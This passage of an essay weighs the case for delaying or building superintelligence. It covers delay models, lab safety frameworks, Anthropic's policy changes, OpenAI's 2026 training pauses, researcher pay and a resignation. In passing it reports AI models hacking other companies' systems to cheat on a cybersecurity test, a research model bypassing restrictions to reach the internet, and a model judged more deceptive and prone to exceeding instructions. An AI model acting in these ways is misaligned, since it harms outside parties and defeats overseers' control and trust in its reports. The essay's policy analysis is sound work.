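These calculations count only people now alive, as Bostrom acknowledges. Including future generations makes caution far more attractive. Suppose that if humanity survives, 100 times as many people will be born as are alive today, and that each of their lives counts as much as ours. During a ten-year delay, 7.5% of people now alive would still die, but most future people would be born after superintelligence arrived, with or without the delay. The delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the extinction risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points, roughly a hundredth of the earlier threshold. In 2003, Bostrom showed that on this view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

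Other dangers limit how long it makes sense to delay AI. If nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove that risk, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. The delay would lower the overall risk of extinction only if it cut the risk from AI by more than that. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In that case, faster growth could improve the odds of long-run survival even if it raised the risk for a while.

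*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these background dangers against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always make humanity safer. For example, a technique that halves the risk of launching could persuade a selfish developer to launch years earlier.

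Some philosophers deny that people who never exist lose anything, so they will give little weight to the number of future lives that extinction would prevent. Better forecasts of AI wouldn't settle this ethical disagreement. But someone who works on AI safety because extinction would destroy humanity's long future can't consistently ignore that future when defending a fast launch.

### Who agreed to the operation?

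Nobody can opt out of an extinction risk the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* objects to giving private companies so much power over the human future. Carlsmith, who works for one of them, agrees that no company should be able to impose such a risk. *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom's response to Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei, calls speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, so on Bostrom's account he has more to gain from haste than most people.

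Defenders can reply that delay also affects people who never agreed to it, such as a patient with an incurable disease who has to wait ten years for a cure. If every decision about superintelligence required unanimous consent, nobody could build it or forbid it. This is a good argument against requiring unanimity, but it doesn't explain why a lab should decide. An elected government could weigh the patient's interests against everyone else's, and voters could remove that government. Most people also think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which is why a surgeon may not kill one patient to give organs to five others.

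The public's hopes only partly match the researchers' vision. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, but 64% feared job losses. In highlights of her interview published by Qureshi, the podcast's host, Sun says that universal basic income is extremely unpopular among Americans because most people want to work, and that many people don't want to live forever. She often hears people ask where the promised cures are. Hoping for a cancer cure also doesn't amount to consenting to a 10% chance of extinction to get one.

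Some of the cures may not require superintelligence. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how Claude has already designed new protein binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target and could become the basis of drugs. If AI that people can control would cure most diseases anyway, a defender of superintelligence can count only the additional cures, or how much sooner cures would arrive. Bostrom accepts that with better medicine, fewer people would die during the wait. In one of his scenarios with a 50% initial risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates have already fallen to the level he expects after a successful launch.

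Because the formula uses an average, it also ignores how unfairly the benefits might be divided. Suppose half of humanity gets 400 more years and the other half never receives the treatments and gets only 40. The average is then 220 years, so the formula still allows a risk of up to 82%, even though any risk shortens expected life for everyone in the excluded half. A policy that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the survivors 1,400 years would also pass, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Bostrom doesn't recommend any such policy, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support particular prescriptions.

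Anthropic's report lists benefits "shared by everyone" among the company's goals and gives examples of Claude helping health workers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Burkina Faso. These examples show that poor countries can benefit from AI early, but they are weak evidence about who would receive a treatment for ageing, especially if a few companies or governments controlled it.

The numbers in all these calculations are guesses. If L is 400, the simple formula favors building superintelligence at any risk below 90%, so it gives the same answer whether the risk is 5% or 50%. Uncertainty about p(doom) therefore does little to weaken the case for building superintelligence now rather than never. It weakens the case for building it now rather than later much more, because that case depends on how quickly the risk would fall during a delay. Nobody knows that rate, and the people estimating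 it may stand to profit from a fast launch.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expects people to use Bostrom's paper as general support for acceleration, even though the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". Someone replying in the same discussion concedes that counting only existing people is not the right view all things considered, but defends studying that view as one part of a more complicated ethics. That seems a reasonable use of the model, but a researcher who cites the 97% figure as a reason to build now is not using it that way.

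### If extinction isn't the worst outcome

Successionists reject the assumption in the simple formula that a future without humans is worth nothing. If a successionist values a future run by AI systems at S, building superintelligence has an expected value of (1 − p) × L + p × S, where p is the probability of extinction and L is the value of the future if humans survive. If L and S are both greater than 40, the value of not building, then building is better even if extinction is certain, so a higher p(doom) would give this person no reason to stop.

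The best argument for this view starts from the idea that minds and their experiences are what matter, whatever the minds are made of. Parents usually hope that their children will outlive and surpass them. A successionist might say that if AI systems could have richer lives than humans and achieve more, it would be narrow-minded to insist that the future belong to our own species.

But nobody knows whether such systems would have experiences. A superintelligence that escaped human control might also fill the future with something that neither successionists nor anyone else would value. Even if it created a wonderful future, it would have killed eight billion people in the process, and most people don't think that greater intelligence gives anyone the right to do that. Valuing AI minds doesn't require accepting human extinction, because humans and AIs could share the future.

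One very influential person in AI told Sun that he was far more interested in what AI systems would be doing with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun thinks some people reach this position because they believe a more intelligent species deserves more, and others because they find it an interesting thought experiment. She considers such views niche, but they worry her because some prominent people hold them, and because it is hard to agree on safety policy with someone who doesn't care whether humans stay in control.

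## Building now and stopping later

Researchers who want humans to stay in control can defend their current work by pointing out that today's models don't threaten that control. On this view, people may keep building AI until it reaches a defined level of danger, but must then stop. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, comes close to this position in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Ball didn't know whether or when slowing AI down would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so.

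Waiting for a threshold avoids delays that add little safety. If AI will help cure diseases, people will die who could have been saved without a pause that came years before the danger. A late pause may also achieve more than an early one. Another commenter in Mowshowitz's post thinks that stopping for a year at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but has been shocked by how much AI agents now speed up the best safety researchers. If agents double these researchers' speed, they can do a year's worth of work in a six-month pause, provided the agents aren't also speeding up capabilities research during it.

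Stronger models also produce evidence that weaker ones can't. When Anthropic wrote its first safety framework in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces, so nobody could learn much from them about how agents escape test environments.

People who disagree about the risk can also agree on this position. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of a dangerous model this decade expects to give up almost nothing by promising to stop, and someone who thinks the chance is 50% gets a real safeguard. But the sceptic agreed because the promise seemed to require no sacrifice, and may want to renegotiate once it does.

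### Thresholds, tests and responses

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy linking levels of AI capability to required safeguards or a halt. Anthropic describes its own as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, the company must have strong protections against misuse and theft of the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

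OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company may not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A model can cause harm from inside a lab, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into other companies' systems.

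Testers try to bring out everything a model can do, because a determined attacker would. They also have to test often enough that a model doesn't become dangerous before safeguards are ready. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Suppose a lab moving at that speed tests every six months and needs three more months to build safeguards. In those nine months, its models could advance by 18 months of progress at the old pace. The lab therefore has to set its threshold for building safeguards at least that far below the dangerous level.

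### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, grouping safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Anthropic had therefore promised to pause at some thresholds before defining them, since the policy left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

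In October 2024 Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how it would apply that commitment. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, only more tests. The normal interval between full assessments grew from three months to six. Anthropic also made some rules stricter, adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and requiring its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

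Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed its staff to develop better filters against weapons-related requests, which went into use with the other ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments "if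 competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had little interest in regulation, and a company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers it "currently not possible" to secure systems against the top-priority operations of the most capable governments. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet. It deserves some credit for declining to do so because this would have undermined the policy's intent.

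Still, a promise to pause matters most when rivals won't pause. Anthropic withdrew its promise while conceding that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept two commitments to delay development. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model, it would delay its own until it could make a strong safety case. It would also delay if every competitor at that level had strong safety measures and its own were weaker. Neither commitment applies if even one competitor is close behind and has weak safety measures, and Anthropic says it risks facing this situation.

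The policy also lets the company justify going ahead by arguing that its models add relatively little to the risk other developers already impose. This is the replaceability argument again, made by a company instead of an employee. When the argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve that decision. Anthropic had revised version 3.0 of the policy three times by the end of May.

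### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of several frontier labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over its own development.

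The workers described in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) wanted to be able to pause, but they did not ask anyone to slow down now or say what would justify slowing down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

The launch-day list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival lab. Musk's company was conspicuously missing, according to Mowshowitz.

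On the evening of the launch, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are based on LinkedIn employee counts, which include salespeople and lawyers, so the percentages among researchers could be quite different.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI added that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Given these endorsements, their employees probably needed little courage to sign, though those who signed anonymously may have seen it differently.

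The signatories also wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed too, but opposes stopping. Nate Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that the wording was too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz thinks the letter went about as far as it could without losing important signatures. He is probably right, but people who agreed on the need for a way to slow or stop AI development may not agree on when to use it. In October, OpenAI was still promising concrete proposals for pacing "soon" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

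### What stopped in 2026

OpenAI has paused some of its training twice. It made the first pause because of the July break-ins and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking ability (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models it intended to release. It then restarted that training with tighter isolation and more monitoring. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant part of its work on Astra. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

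OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. By the end of the month, OpenAI had put Astra on the market with stronger safeguards. This followed the company's framework, which treats a Critical rating as a reason for more protection but not necessarily for a lasting halt.

The second pause began after a research model bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and reached the internet on 20 September. The company stopped that training run and later halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days after the incident, but the wider halt began later and so may have been shorter. Reinforcement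 learning and internal use of the models resumed, but OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training. The company expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

On 28 September OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*) explains that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company kept the base model and planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on it.

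In August, Anthropic held that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By November, Shaya Zarkesh had credited the company in an open letter with delaying its next large training run. Praise from a critic is decent evidence of restraint, but a delay is harder to assess than a pause because outsiders don't know when the run would otherwise have started.

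These stops show that a leading lab can halt valuable work and stay in business. But both of OpenAI's training pauses followed an accident. Someone who fears extinction needs the lab to stop before the accident, because a lab can learn from an accident only if people survive it.

### Why the stopping point moves

A lab's threshold for stopping can shift without anyone deciding to ignore it. Suppose each new model carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. A lab that would never accept a 10% risk might accept each model because it is hardly riskier than the last. After 20 models, the total risk is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. A limit on total risk would prevent this only if someone tracked the total from the first model.

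Stopping also becomes harder as a lab grows, because more customers, staff and investors rely on its next model. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

The rising cost matters more when tests are uncertain. Let q be a lab's confidence that a model has crossed the threshold, H the harm that stopping would prevent if it has, and C the cost of stopping. The lab gains by stopping only if q × H is greater than C, or

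q > C/H.

Suppose a lab puts the harm from continuing with a dangerous system at 100 and the commercial cost of stopping at 10. It should stop once it is more than 10% sure the system is dangerous. If the cost of stopping rises to 60 as the lab grows, it has to be more than 60% sure. A test that leaves it 40% sure would have stopped the lab when it was small but won't now, although the test and the level of danger it checks for are the same. If the lab gave everyone's death its full weight, the harm would far exceed any commercial cost, but the lab may count mainly the harm to itself.

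Anthropic's experience suggests that such uncertainty is common. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with people take so long that stronger models exist by the time the results arrive. Anthropic says that it has applied the stricter safeguards in such cases, but that its doubts made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Experts also disagreed about OpenAI's July break-ins. Several outside specialists told Fortune that the models involved may have crossed the Critical threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July.

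The people who settle these doubts usually profit if the work continues. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on most risk assessments. At OpenAI, an internal group advises the company's leaders, who can reject its advice, and a board committee that includes Paul Christiano oversees the process. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but calls it "negligent and naive" to leave such decisions to any private company. Companies don't always choose profit, since withholding the model went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest. But competitors that trail OpenAI have even more to gain from taking the risk.

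### Los Alamos after the German threat

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. He believed that only the threat of retaliation could then stop Hitler from using it. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalls learning late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their project. He no longer had a reason to take part, so he asked to leave and returned to Britain. The work at Los Alamos continued, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

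The reason Rotblat's colleagues most often gave him for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb might end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives, and planned to work to prevent its further use once there was peace. Some agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat ended, but feared for their careers. According to Rotblat, the scientists who gave these reasons were a minority, and most of their colleagues were content to let others decide what happened to their work.

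Manhattan Project scientists who planned to speak up after the test, or after the war, had postponed their stopping point. By the time it came, the bomb existed and they had much less power over it.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because Rotblat's colleagues kept building after a reason for it had disappeared, whereas a safety framework is supposed to detect a new danger, which may be harder to recognise. His case applies more directly to people who build AI because of China. They should be able to say what evidence about China would make them stop.

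### What would make a threshold binding

A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did, so a threshold is binding only if someone outside the company can order a halt. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and could supply some of that judgement, but would need legal authority to enforce it. According to Anthropic, California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish safety frameworks. This is much weaker than requiring them to stop. In September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

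The rule would also have to specify what happens when tests are inconclusive. If a developer had to show with 95% confidence that its model was below the threshold, the lab that was 40% sure its model had crossed it would have to stop, however expensive that was. Such a rule would sometimes hold back harmless models, and might do so often if biological tests remain as ambiguous as Anthropic describes. Patients waiting for new medicines would be among those harmed by the delays. The rule would also have to cover every developer near the frontier, or the careful ones would have the same reason to abandon it that Anthropic gave in February.

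Researchers can set their own thresholds for stopping without waiting for a law. They can write down what would make them resign, show it to a friend who doesn't work in AI, and save enough money to leave. Anthropic ended its promise to pause in February 2026, and anyone who had joined because of that promise would have had to decide whether to leave.

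## Curiosity, pay and a sense of mission

People can save enough money to quit more easily at a frontier lab than at almost any other employer, but the pay also helps keep them there. They also stay because they enjoy the research and believe the lab is doing something important for the world. None of these motives is evidence that superintelligence is worth a 10% chance of extinction, but they help explain why people who are unsure about the arguments still go to work.

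### The pleasure of discovery

At a conference in London in 2015, Hinton told Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give "the usual arguments", but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) compares this with a remark by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the first atomic bomb. Oppenheimer told a 1954 Atomic Energy Commission hearing that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only once it works.

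Hinton's answer is unusually candid because he himself dismissed the arguments. He already doubted that people could control AI, and told the magazine's reporter that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he thought AI wouldn't arrive before 2070. His remark is good evidence that curiosity can outweigh a serious but distant worry, but weaker evidence about researchers who expect the danger within ten years.

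Building first and arguing later, as Oppenheimer described, is also riskier with AI. An atomic bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it, so the physicists had at least a few weeks to argue after the test. A superintelligence could act as soon as it worked, before people had time to argue about what to do with it.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told the same conference that the company's first step was to "solve intelligence" and its second was to use it to solve everything else. For a scientist, that is a hard problem whose solution would make all the others solvable. According to Sun, Luke Nosek, the investor who rescued DeepMind, similarly thought that an invention to end all inventions would be about the coolest thing ever.

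Sun says much less about the fun of the work than about abundance or money when she describes her interviews with today's researchers. Perhaps they enjoy it less than Hinton did, but curiosity is also an awkward reason to give for work that might cause human extinction. Curiosity was the reason Rotblat heard most often from the physicists who stayed at Los Alamos after the German threat had gone.

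### What the labs pay

Anthropic spent an average of $106,920 a month on each employee in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year, according to Kabir's *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026). This average includes people who aren't researchers, and a few very large packages could pull it well above what a typical employee earns. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) puts stock-based pay at $1.07 billion for the quarter, which would be about 63% of the $1.7 billion total.

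OpenAI's British subsidiary paid even more. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that it had 110 staff on average that year and spent about £2.3 million on each. The breakdown in BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* works out at roughly £790,000 in salary and £1.5 million in shares per person. The £2.3 million average was about twice the previous year's and 58 times what a typical full-time worker in Britain earns.

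The most sought-after researchers get even larger offers, which are harder to verify. In July 2025, reports said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million to build a superintelligence team. Altman and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making offers, and Mann called the price cheap compared with the value such people create. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. The Chinese commentator 宁 argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026) that companies base these prices on how much they would lose if a rival hired the person instead.

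Founders can gain far more than salaried researchers. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold nearly equal stakes worth about $200 billion in total, or about $29 billion each, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026).

Shares keep people at a company in a way that salaries don't. An employee typically receives a grant of equity on joining, but it vests over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. Suppose a researcher joined Anthropic in May 2025 with a grant worth $1 million, vesting evenly over four years. Investors had valued the company at $58 billion, and about a year later they valued it at $900 billion, according to Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*. If we ignore dilution from newly issued shares, the vested quarter would by then be worth $3.9 million, and the researcher would give up $11.6 million by resigning.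 Jacob Coxon forfeited equity when he resigned.

Employees keep their vested shares if they leave, but shares in a private company are hard to sell, and employees may owe tax on them before getting any cash. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore arranged sales for their staff. Wilson cites an estimate that early employees and investors at the two companies sold about $14 billion of shares in five years, of which more than $9 billion went to OpenAI employees. These sales help to keep people who would otherwise be frustrated with wealth they can't spend, but they also give people enough money to quit.

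Fear of extinction does little to offset such pay for someone purely selfish. Suppose again that an engineer's career raises the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million, and that each life is worth $10 million, which is in the range American regulators use. The added risk is then worth ten cents for the engineer's own life and $800 million for all eight billion people. The engineer keeps the pay but shares the risk with everyone else, so even a p(doom) of 50% gives a selfish person almost no reason to resign.

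### The "permanent underclass"

Some young workers want equity because they think they will soon be unable to earn a living without it. Sun explained the reasoning in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* If machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people, the wealthy would rent machines instead of hiring workers. Wages would disappear, and people could no longer work their way up. Those who already owned capital would get richer, while everyone else would live on welfare or do menial physical work.

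Shares in an AI company look like insurance against a collapse in wages, because they should gain value if that happens. At a 5% return, someone who lost a $150,000 salary and had $50,000 in savings would have $2,500 a year to live on, while a lab employee with $5 million in shares would have $250,000. The insurance is useless if AI kills everyone, and a government might tax much of it away. People who join a lab to avoid ending up in an underclass also help build the machines that they expect to create one.

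Sun thinks this belief influences career choices. She told 80,000 Hours that a close friend, a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley, said about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early, within a few years of starting, to take jobs at AI labs. The friend said they had shaped their dissertations around the research most likely to get them hired. Sun has also seen many independent writers and policy thinkers leave their roles for lab jobs. She says she wouldn't have written about the underclass if she hadn't had many conversations with young workers who joined a lab specifically because they feared being trapped in that underclass.

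This evidence is anecdotal. The Berkeley story is second-hand and concerns one cohort, whose size Sun didn't give. The students could also have left for better pay or more computing power without worrying about an underclass. Sun (2026) says in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* that her New York Times essay on the subject drew on more than 50 interviews, but these included economists and policymakers, and she wasn't counting lab employees' motives. She treats the phrase as partly a joke and says most people don't literally believe it, but that the vast majority of her contacts in AI expect AI by default to increase inequality and make it harder to get ahead.

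They could be wrong about how fast this will happen. Sun points out that many of them have only worked in software, which is unusually easy to automate because there is so much code to train on and a computer can check whether a program runs. The argument for working at a lab to get a stake is also weaker once the lab is listed on the stock market, because anyone with savings can then buy shares, though a 25-year-old with no savings still can't.

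### Work that feels like service

Under its 2018 charter, OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic has written its mission into its legal purpose, which is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company must balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others it affects. Its employees other than the founders will receive a special class of shares that pays nothing but lets them vote on a few matters.

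Such promises help with recruitment. When Google bought DeepMind, reportedly for half a billion dollars, DeepMind insisted that nobody use its work for espionage or defence and that an ethics board oversee the research as it drew closer to its goal. Sun thinks an executive who doesn't care much about safety may pretend to, because the best researchers do care and wouldn't otherwise join. She suspects Altman of doing this in some of his statements. She can't know what he privately believes, but labs have a clear incentive to talk about safety, so such talk is weak evidence of their priorities.

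Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic worries about recruits who care more about the money than the mission, and that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for its interviews. The founder of one coaching company said the expense made sense if it raised a person's salary by $200,000. Coaching can presumably also help candidates sound committed to the mission.

Many employees are clearly committed to the mission. Carlsmith joined Anthropic hoping to do good there, and even Zarkesh, who quit in protest, says the staff are unusually altruistic. An employee with colleagues like these can feel that staying helps prevent a disaster and that resigning would mean deserting the people trying to prevent it.

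Colleagues are often friends too. Qureshi, Sun's interviewer, described people in AI who live together, read the same books and go to the same parties, and Sun agreed that this insularity accounts for much of the gap between them and the public. These close ties probably also make leaving harder, because a researcher who resigns on principle may be implying that their housemates' work is wrong. Some who stay are uneasy. Sun told Truex that people at AI labs and investment firms had urged her to publicise dangers that their employers won't let them discuss.

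### What would weaken each motive

Researchers who stay out of curiosity might leave for a problem that interested them just as much. Some safety research outside the labs might be interesting enough, though few other places have as much computing power. Recursive self-improvement could also make the work less enjoyable, since the discoveries would no longer be the researchers' own if AI took over the research.

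Money tends to matter less to people who already have enough of it. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta reportedly recruited with a package worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. 宁 cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. High pay evidently didn't keep them, though many may have gone to labs that paid as well. In the same figures, researchers at Anthropic have a median tenure of only 0.8 years, mostly because of growth. If a research staff grows by 150% in a year, at least 60% of its members have been there for less than a year.

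But people who expect wages to disappear for good will struggle to say how much is enough, and a rising share price makes each further year of vesting harder to give up. Some may want the money for other people. Sun expects large donations from employees who get rich from the stock listings, and someone who plans to fund safety research could think another year at the lab is worth it for that alone. A public share in AI's profits might reassure those who mainly fear the underclass more than a bigger bonus would. Sun half-jokingly suggests sending every American a cheque, although her aim is to win over the public.

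A sense of mission depends on trust in its leaders. Employees who joined for the mission may turn against leaders who seem to have betrayed it, and in a close community many could do so at once. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt inside their own companies. But people who lose faith in a lab may still want to build AI. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI and started a competitor.

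Mixed motives don't make an argument false. A researcher with $11.6 million in unvested shares may be right that China would carry on if American labs stopped, just as a surgeon who earns $20,000 from an operation may be right that the patient needs it. Anyone can check the researcher's claim against what is known about China's chips and models. Pay may influence which arguments the researcher finds convincing, but it matters most when outsiders have to take an employee's word, such as on how careful the lab is internally. On that question, it makes sense to get a second opinion from someone who owns no shares.

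## The case for leaving or refusing

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 because he had concluded that he shouldn't help to build something that might kill everyone. He had worked there for four months and owned no shares in the company, since employees' shares start to vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but that gives him a reason to keep quiet about the dangers of AI.

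### What Coxon alleged

Coxon, who is 27 and British, studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in 2023. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Many researchers who resigned with public warnings before him had worked on safety, whereas Coxon's job was to make AI more capable.

He gave his reasons in a TIME interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. He had concluded that AI development was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, though no single breakthrough changed his mind. OpenAI had recently announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, after about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. He feared what would happen once AI research itself progressed like that. He was also alarmed by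 the July break-ins, in which OpenAI's models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

A conversation at work settled the matter for Coxon. He described it to New York magazine, which published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October. He had talked to Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year, according to the Chinese commentator 经叔 (2026). Some of the people involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time, and had even less hope of international cooperation. Coxon had always assumed that all of society would take superintelligence seriously by the time it was close.

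*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the thread in which Coxon announced his resignation. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought trying to solve alignment in a hurry would require "extraordinary confidence" that no better course was available.

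Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to race. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not claim it was fake. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, correctly told Fortune (2026) that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he described no specific wrongdoing. Coxon revealed no secrets, but his complaint doesn't depend on any, because he objects to what the companies openly say they are trying to build.

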